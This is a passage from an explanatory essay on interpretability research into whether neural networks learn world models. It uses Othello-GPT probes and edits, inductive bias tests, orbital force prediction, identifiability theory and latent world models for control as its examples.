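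Its compression score is harder to interpret. In championship games, the next move depends on who is playing as well as on the board, so the board is only part of the latent state. Two openings can lead to the same board but suggest players of different strength or style. Even a perfect predictor of human moves could therefore give different forecasts for the same board, and a weak move might have a probability above the 0.01 threshold after one opening and below it after the other. Predicting an illegal move is still an error, but a network could have a compression score of zero and still encode the board fairly well.

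The synthetic version's score of 0.98 is also weak evidence about the late game, where Nanda and colleagues found the board encoding less accurate. To find different histories with the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and used boards that appeared in at least two. Random games soon diverge, so most of these boards must come from the first few moves.

### Do other networks arrive at the same board?

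In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the synthetic games, each model's top move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the results worse.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models for two moves in a row. The error rates then rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, even for models trained on all the synthetic games. They connect this with the difficulty of long-term planning, but choosing a second legal move doesn't require planning. If each move were illegal less than 0.1% of the time, a pair of moves should include an illegal one less than 0.2% of the time. The higher error rates suggest either that the models track the board less reliably after their own moves or that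 the two tests differ in some other way.

To avoid the weaknesses of probes, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games, then measured how closely the mapped activations matched the other model's in direction. They also fitted maps without specifying which activations were paired. The similarities ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%, although the abstract gives a maximum of 99%. The embeddings of neighbouring squares also tended to be similar in the paper's examples, so the models had learned some of the board's layout.

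Yuan and Søgaard's claim that this is stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work is doubtful, because the comparison never involves the true board. Two models could be similar because both encode the board, or because both encode the list of moves they received. The similarity scores also come from versions trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, those versions of BART and Mistral produced illegal moves about a third of the time, yet their similarity was 97.2%, the highest in the table, so such a high score evidently doesn't require an accurate encoding of the board. Since Yuan and Søgaard did not edit any activations, their results provide no evidence about whether the models use the board state.

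### How an edit can mislead

The claim that the network uses the state it encodes therefore depends on the edits. A state that can be read from a network but has no effect on its output, like the circle in the four-room network with two groups of neurons, would fail this test. But a successful edit can also be misleading.

The edit may create activations that never occur in normal use. Suppose a network for the four rooms encodes the room, but the encoding affects the output only when it is far stronger than any real history makes it. A large edit could then change the probability of the bell, even though the encoded room has no effect on real walks. Experimenters can reduce this risk by keeping edits small, or by swapping activations between real histories so that each part of the edited state comes from normal use.

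This explanation is not very plausible for Othello. The edits on unreachable boards must produce unusual combinations, but a network that had simply been disrupted would probably make mistakes. It would be unlikely to give the complete list of legal moves for a particular altered board. Both studies used only an unedited network as the baseline. A random edit of the same size would have been a useful addition, but the precision of the result largely makes up for the lack of one.

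We could also mistake partial use of the board encoding for full use. The edits show that changing a disc changes the moves, but the network may not always get its moves from the board, and the late-game results suggest that it sometimes doesn't. To test for partial use, we would have to remove the board encoding and measure how many correct moves remain.

Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm, which shows why the form of the edit matters too. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations and that, for each possible output, some activations produce it. An unrestricted map can then identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would do after the change, and produce activations that give this answer, so the map does the algorithm's computation, not the network. With powerful maps, Sutter and colleagues even matched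 an algorithm to small language models that could not do the task.

A map of this kind could produce the Othello result spuriously, by identifying the game and looking up the moves for the altered board. The two-layer probe is much too weak for that, but adding a vector guards against it better, because the same vector is used in every game and so can't depend on which game is being played. The experiment by Nanda and colleagues therefore has a stronger safeguard than the original, as well as being simpler.

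### Information, use and error

*Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the network must use that information for its task. It must also be possible for the activations to *misrepresent* the property, so that the network can be wrong about it.

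Information alone can't provide the last of these. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person wearing prisms who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the object as anyone else's, so the amount of information gives no reason to call it mistaken. Probes have the same limitation. If a network had "mine" and "yours" reversed for one square and chose its moves accordingly, a probe fitted to that square would learn the reversed code and score perfectly. Editing the encoding would expose the reversal, because moving it towards what the probe labels "mine" would make the network play as if the disc were the opponent's.

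*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network that checks whether inputs are the same. In one variant, an internal variable wrongly indicates that two inputs match, which helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

For Othello-GPT, the probes provide evidence that the network encodes information about the board, and the edits provide evidence that it uses that information. The edits also deliberately cause misrepresentation, since the encoded board then differs from the real one and the moves follow the encoded board. Finding such misrepresentation in ordinary games would be more informative. One could collect the network's rare illegal moves and check whether they would have been legal on the board that the probe decodes. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the Manhattan network, which made impossible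 turns when its encoding of position weakened.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) largely agrees with Harding about information and use, but disputes the third criterion, misrepresentation. It argues that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain failure, just as representation alone doesn't explain success. In Othello, for example, an error about one disc in a distant corner may leave every legal move unchanged, while a network that represents the board perfectly could still apply the rules badly. Misrepresentation is therefore more useful as a way to investigate particular errors than as a condition every world model has to meet.

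### Can a collection of local rules be a world model?

Even if jylin04 and colleagues are right that Othello-GPT has no general procedure for working out the board, it can still have a world model by the 2025 definition. That definition concerns what the activations encode and whether the output depends on it, not how the first part of the network arrives at the encoding.

There is also good reason to expect many local rules. Whether a move is legal depends on lines of discs, so any program has to check those lines. An ordinary program uses a short loop, but a transformer has to make many of the checks at the same time, with separate neurons for separate squares. In a comment on the analysis, one reader compares the rules to circuits that add numbers quickly, where each part performs a trivial logical step and nothing looks like an algorithm. The reader suggests asking whether a short description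 could generate all the rules. If so, the collection may amount to a single algorithm carried out in parallel.

The opposing answer is that the network's rules don't generalize as people expect a world model to. Someone who understands Othello can play on a larger board or spot a capture along an unfamiliar line, but a rule about A4, B4 and C4 applies only to those squares. The network also makes occasional illegal moves that a short program would never make, even though it has about 25 million parameters. jylin04 and colleagues suspect that these moves come from rare positions where the rules fail, but they did not test this.

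In the original four rooms, a network could store a separate rule for every short string of moves since the last bell, such as "after B R, the room is 1" and "after B R R, the room is 2". Another network could count moves modulo 4. If both store the room in the same way, the same probe and the same edits work on both for ordinary walks. The networks differ after a long stretch without a bell, when the first has no rule that applies. On the 2025 definition, the first network has a local world model, and the disagreement is about how wide a range the model must cover to count as a world model.

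We could measure that range in Othello by removing from the training data every game in which a player captures discs along one chosen line, then testing the network on positions where such a capture is possible. A network with a general rule for captures should handle these positions, whereas one with separate rules for each line should fail. Leaving out the games that began with C5 did not test this, because games with other openings include captures along the same lines.

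## How much of the state must be recovered, and in which form?

Whether a network has learned the state depends on how much of it the network must recover, and in which form. A network falls short of a full world model if its rules cover only some situations or if it merges situations that differ. In the four-room example, a network can predict the next token by recording only whether the walker is in room 0, merging the other three rooms. A network could also keep all four rooms apart but encode them in a form that a probe for room numbers would miss.

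### Boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, many different boards have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict moves groups these boards when it learns a new task, as a network for the rooms might group rooms 1, 2 and 3. They tested this in 2025 with their inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes networks on randomly labelled histories.

In random games, two histories that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order. A network could therefore score well using only which moves had occurred, without computing any colours. To make this harder, the researchers used 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves, and cut each one off after every move to get 2,100 histories. In the table, R-IB is high when histories with the same board get the same prediction, and D-IB is high when histories with different boards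 get different ones.

| Network | R-IB untrained | R-IB trained | D-IB untrained | D-IB trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training raised R-IB for every network except the transformer, whose score hardly changed, so the transformer did not become more consistent in how it treated histories that lead to the same board. Its D-IB fell, which means it treated different boards more alike after training.

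To test the grouping hypothesis, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB by whether the two boards have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. On the most plausible reading of their scale, these scores correspond to the following rates of disagreement between two predictions.

| Two histories end in | Trained transformer | Learner that uses the board | Learner that uses only the legal moves |
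|---|---|---|---|
| the same board | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| different boards, same legal moves | 23% | 50% | 0% |
| different boards, different legal moves | 31% | 50% | 50% |

The transformer's predictions for two boards differed more often when the boards had different legal moves, as the hypothesis implies, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. But the transformer did not completely merge boards that had the same legal moves. Its predictions differed more often for two such boards than for two histories that led to the same board.

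Grouping also explains very little of the low overall score. The overall D-IB of 0.624 averages over both kinds of pair and almost equals the 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, so at most about 1% of the pairs can have had the same legal moves. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from boards that the network must already tell apart to predict the next move.

Some of this shortfall may not be a fault. A learner that uses the board can give two boards different answers only if it has some information about their labels. The researchers labelled 100 histories at a time, which probably left many boards unlabelled, and a sensible learner might give all of those the same answer. This would also help explain why D-IB rose so much with more labelled examples.

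They also looked for grouping by fine-tuning networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board. This suggests grouping, but a single wrong disc often leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that made random mistakes would also produce wrong boards with the right legal moves. A comparison with boards that contain the same number of random errors would show whether the network's mistakes fall disproportionately on discs that don't affect the legal moves.

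Another experiment in the same study suggests that the trained transformer had information beyond which moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, which the legal moves don't determine. The untrained transformer reached 75.4% accuracy and the trained one 95.6%. Training also helped with two questions about where black's discs were. The researchers report that networks with better probe scores generally did better on these questions, but the untrained transformer did worse than the trained one despite having higher R-IB and D-IB.

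### Orbits without forces

The same study trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems. Each sequence lists the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals. After training on 10 million sequences, the network predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it was last seen.

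In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The force between a planet and its sun follows from the state:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the forces on the planets of our solar system, using 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions.

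The search for a force law gave a different law for each of five samples of systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, the researchers predicted each force from the two training cases whose true states were most similar to that of the case being predicted. The same search recovered Newton's law from those predictions for every sample.

All five formulas describe samples of predictions from one fine-tuned network, and three of them leave out distance altogether. They don't show that the network applies five different laws, because if its predictions match no short formula, the search returns whatever accidental pattern best fits each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they give little evidence of what the predictions do follow.

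The network also had to predict the force on each planet, which is proportional to the planet's mass. The planet's positions barely reveal that mass, because it has almost no effect on the orbit when the sun is much heavier. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying the force at two points on every test orbit. They also repeated the work with two bodies of similar mass, and the search still did not find Newton's law. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet to remove its mass from the problem, and the network still failed. Missing information about mass therefore can't be the only reason for its failure.

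### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of 768 numbers. These lists are initially random, so those of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

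In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe recovered a bin's coordinate from its 768 numbers with an R² of only about 0.86. Seen through this probe, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't calculate the force from such a map, because the force depends on an accurate distance. In smaller experiments, they found that the error of the map followed

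1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. But the probe examined only the network's input layer. A network that predicts positions so accurately must separate neighbouring positions somewhere in its later layers.

Supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map, but it also lets small errors grow when the network builds on its own predictions. Liu and colleagues reduced this growth by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that predicted numbers outperformed networks that predicted bins, whatever the size of the training set.

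These changes still did not produce a clean encoding of the force. That required limiting how many past positions the network receives. If M is the mass of the sun and **r** is the planet's position relative to it, then for a short time step Δt

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t) / |**r**(t)|³

The last term contains the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one if GM is known. With more positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Kepler did. Linear probes gave these approximate R² values:

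| Quantities | Network receives 2 positions | Network receives 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size and components of the force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Axes and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks that received more positions predicted further ahead with smaller errors, although their solution looks less like Newton's.

The 0.999 for force at two positions is weaker evidence than it appears. The equation can be rearranged to express the acceleration as a weighted sum of the next position and the two that the network received. A linear probe can therefore roughly recover the components of the force from any network that predicts well and still represents its inputs, whatever method the network uses. The setting is also simpler than the original one, because every sun has the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the masses differ, so a network would need at least three positions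 to determine the next.

### Another state, or none?

If we know the sun's mass and which way the planet travels around its ellipse, the ellipse and the planet's current position determine its velocity. Position and velocity also determine the ellipse. Either description determines the planet's future motion, so a network that encodes the ellipse and position has learned the latent state, but in different coordinates from position and velocity. These coordinates are convenient because the ellipse stays the same while the planet moves along it.

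The two descriptions differ in situations absent from the training data. If another star passed close to the planet, we could extend Newton's rule by adding one more force, but the old ellipse would no longer apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks will generalise better for this reason.

The original network may have held something like an ellipse too. This is a plausible guess, since Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in networks they had trained themselves. The poor force predictions don't rule it out, because fine-tuning is an indirect test of what a network contains. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a good result may come from what the network learned during fine-tuning. A poor result may mean that the state is there, but in a form the network can't learn to use from a few examples. Comparing the network with an untrained one helps only in interpreting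 good results.

In a small experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models released in 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten values were forces. The models' estimates for the other positions were mostly poor. Models of this kind can state Newton's law when asked, so the result shows that they did not apply the law here, but not that they lacked it.

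The probe can still be used to test how a network learns, but a low score alone doesn't show that the network's activations lack the state.

### Recovering the state up to a transformation

If different codes can contain the same information, we need some reason to call one of them the state of the world. The theory of *identifiability* studies when data single out one description of the hidden variables. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, apply it to neural networks. In their set-up, an invertible function turns the latent variables z into an observation x, and the network computes a representation Φ(x). The representation learns the world model up to a set of transformations if, for some transformation T in that set,

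Φ(x) = T(z)

for every z that can occur. If only the identity is allowed, the network must recover z exactly. If every invertible function is allowed, any code that preserves all the information passes.

When the latent variables are continuous, good predictions alone can't narrow down which form of them a network has learned. We can always transform the variables into independent standard Gaussians, rotate those, and reverse the first transformation. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, and they generate the same data if we adjust the observation function to match.

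Zhang and colleagues therefore add an assumption about the learner, which is that it favours simple functions. To make simplicity precise, they write every variable as a string of numbers that are each 1 or −1. Any function of two such numbers has the form

a + bz₁ + cz₂ + dz₁z₂

The function's *degree* is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term with a nonzero coefficient. It is 2 if d is not zero, and at most 1 otherwise.

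In the four-room example, let z₁ be 1 in rooms 0 and 1 and −1 in rooms 2 and 3, and let z₂ be 1 in rooms 0 and 3 and −1 in rooms 1 and 2. Together they identify the room. Their product w = z₁z₂ is 1 in even rooms and −1 in odd ones, so z₁ and w also identify the room. We can compute either pair from the other, since z₂ = z₁w, but they make different tasks simple. With z₁ and w, we can tell whether the room is even from w alone, but we have to multiply to get z₂. With z₁ and z₂, we have z₂ directly but have to multiply to tell whether the room is even.

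| Task | Degree using z₁ and z₂ | Degree using z₁ and w |
|---|---|---|
| Is the walker in room 0 or 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Is the walker in room 0 or 3? | 1 | 2 |
| Is the room number even? | 2 | 1 |
| Is the walker in room 0? | 2 | 2 |

The last task is to determine whether the bell can ring, and it gives no reason to prefer one code over the other. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions, every code that preserves the information does equally well on average.

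Their recovery theorem assumes a different way of generating tasks. For each task, a maximum degree is chosen at random, with every degree from 1 to the number of latent variables having nonzero probability. A random task of at most that degree *in the true variables* is then drawn. As the number of tasks grows, the simplest representation recovers the true variables up to their order and signs.

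Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are the true variables of the rooms, and that the maximum degree is 1 for half the tasks and 2 for the rest. A typical task a + bz₁ + cz₂ has degree 1 in the true code. In the other code, where w = z₁z₂ replaces z₂, the same task becomes a + bz₁ + cz₁w, which has degree 2. The remaining tasks typically have degree 2 in both codes, so the average degree is 1.5 in the true code and 2 in the other. Of the 24 ways to label four rooms with two signs, eight share the lowest average degree, and they differ only by swapping z₁ and z₂ or reversing their signs.

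Multiple tasks are essential because, for a single task, computing the answer directly is never more complex than computing the state first. With several tasks, the learner can compute the state once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less complex if the total reduction in degree across tasks exceeds the square of the number of latent variables. With two variables and a reduction of one degree per task, five tasks are enough.

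The theorem depends on which variables make the tasks simple. If the tasks had been simple in z₁ and w, the simplest representation would have recovered those variables instead. In Othello, for example, the rules for legal moves are simpler in terms of "mine" and "yours" than in terms of black and white, and a linear probe finds the simpler encoding.

The theorem also assumes that each observation fully determines the latent variables, that some tasks require little more than a latent variable itself, and that the learner finds the simplest solution. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the assumption about tasks is often unnecessary. None of this guarantees that ordinary training finds the simplest solution.

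Architecture matters because it affects which functions are easy to compute. If a network could compute w as easily as a single variable but needed more computation for z₂, it might learn the other code for the rooms. Zhang and colleagues prove that recovery still works if the architecture preserves the degrees of the basic functions, and that it can fail otherwise. They also replaced half of the usual nonlinear units in small networks with units that return their input unchanged or square it. The modified networks predicted quadratic and cubic curves much more accurately beyond the training range. The same change reduced a transformer's errors on thrown and colliding objects with speeds and sizes not seen in training, although the standard transformer also had almost no training error.

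### Changes that have to match

An otherwise harmless change to the state can cause errors if the rest of the model doesn't change with it. Suppose a model swaps the names of rooms 1 and 3. Every prediction stays the same if all the rules change to match, so that R, for example, now leads from room 0 to the room called 3. But if only the names change, a planner will send the walker in the wrong direction.

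Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue that strong identifiability is seldom the right target for models that support decisions. A class of models is *strongly identifiable* if any two models in it that imply the same data must be identical. In their example, a robot is at a table with a red block and a blue block. Two models may store the blocks in opposite places and still lead to the same predictions and choices, provided that the effects of the robot's actions are also swapped. Kori and Russo propose letting models differ as much as the intended prediction, intervention or decision allows. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

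Cause and effect need extra care, because different causal structures can produce the same observations. In the data for *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026), for example, a parent variable is positive or negative with equal probability. Each of two children independently has the same sign as the parent with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. The tokens for the three variables appear in random order. If one child instead caused the parent, which caused the other child, the same probabilities would give the same data, so no network can learn from these sequences alone which structure produced them. Yet changing the first child by hand would change the parent in this second structure but not in the real process.

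Prediction requires a belief about the parent. Let λ = log(p / (1 − p)). The correct log-odds that the parent is positive are λ after one positive child, 2λ after two, and 0 after two children that disagree. One negative child gives −λ and two give −2λ, so there are five possible beliefs. With p = 0.8, the probability that the parent is positive is 80% after one positive child and about 94% after two.

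The researchers trained 45 tiny transformers and found a direction in the activations that carries this belief, but with only three values, for positive, negative and undecided evidence. One positive child and two positive children gave nearly the same value along this direction. However, the activations were smaller overall after two children, so the network's final normalisation scaled them up more, which strengthened the evidence. A probe restricted to the belief direction would have missed this difference between one and two positive children, although the network uses it.

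Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the activations along this direction. The forecasts for the parent and the remaining child shifted together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the forecasts, even though it holds only part of the state that prediction depends on.

### A full state in an awkward form

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, ask for more than a state that is sufficient for one task. They call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. Different states of the world must have different encodings, and predicting the next encoding must give the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. If r(s) is the encoding of state s, f is the true rule for the next state after action a, and f̂ is the learned rule, the condition on prediction is

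f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

A network that encoded only whether the walker is in room 0 would fail both conditions.

One study tested three systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple control tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. It had each model predict future encodings without new observations, then compared them with encodings computed from the real observations. In the cart-and-pole task, TD-MPC2's predictions from images had an R² of only 29.6% after ten steps. Supplying the true velocities raised this to 80.8% but hardly changed the reward. TD-MPC2 could therefore control the pole without accurately predicting its own encodings.

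LeWM showed the opposite pattern. Its predictions from images reached 96.7% agreement after ten steps, but its reward was 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. The swing-up takes much longer than ten steps, so accurate short-range predictions were not enough for planning it.

In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider changed the form of the true state without losing information, by passing it through up to three layers of invertible nonlinear mixing before giving it to LeWM. Prediction and reward became worse with each layer, and LeWM solved the task only with no mixing or one layer.

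The form of the state mattered much less when the model did not have to learn anything. In a simulation with the true dynamics, the planner received a similarly mixed state and exact rules for the mixed coordinates. A linear probe recovered the state poorly, but a nonlinear probe recovered it perfectly, and the planner's reward depended on how accurate the dynamics were. An awkward form can therefore support good control, although a network may have trouble learning to predict in it.

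The researchers deliberately used small tasks and present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model. They don't claim that every system of this kind fails in the same way.

### Three different demands

"The network has learned the state" can mean that it has the full state, a state sufficient for some task, or a state in a form that people recognise.

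| Example | Full state | Enough for one task | Form that people recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | which of the four rooms | whether it is room 0, for the next token | a room number or a point on a ring |
| Othello | every disc and the player to move | the legal moves, for a random next move | a board of black and white discs |
| One planet and its sun | masses, positions and velocities | the ellipse and current position, for the orbit | Newton's masses, distances and forces |

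A network can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. Heavy mixing preserves the full state but prevents a linear probe from recovering it. A record of only whether the walker is in room 0 is easy to recognise and is enough to predict the next token, but it leaves out most of the state.

Asking for the full state makes sense only if the data determine it. For example, planetary orbits contain almost no information about a planet's own mass, so a network that fails to recover the mass has not necessarily learned badly. Where the data determine the full state, recovering it is useful because new tasks may depend on distinctions that the original task ignored.

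To claim that a state is sufficient, we have to specify the task and how far ahead the state must predict. In the four-room example, merging rooms 1, 2 and 3 doesn't affect predictions of the next token, but it makes predictions of the next two tokens less accurate.

Whether people recognise the form of an encoded state depends on the concepts they look for as well as on the network. Someone searching for forces, for example, could miss an encoded ellipse. A recognisable form is still useful, because people have to find a state before they can monitor or edit it.
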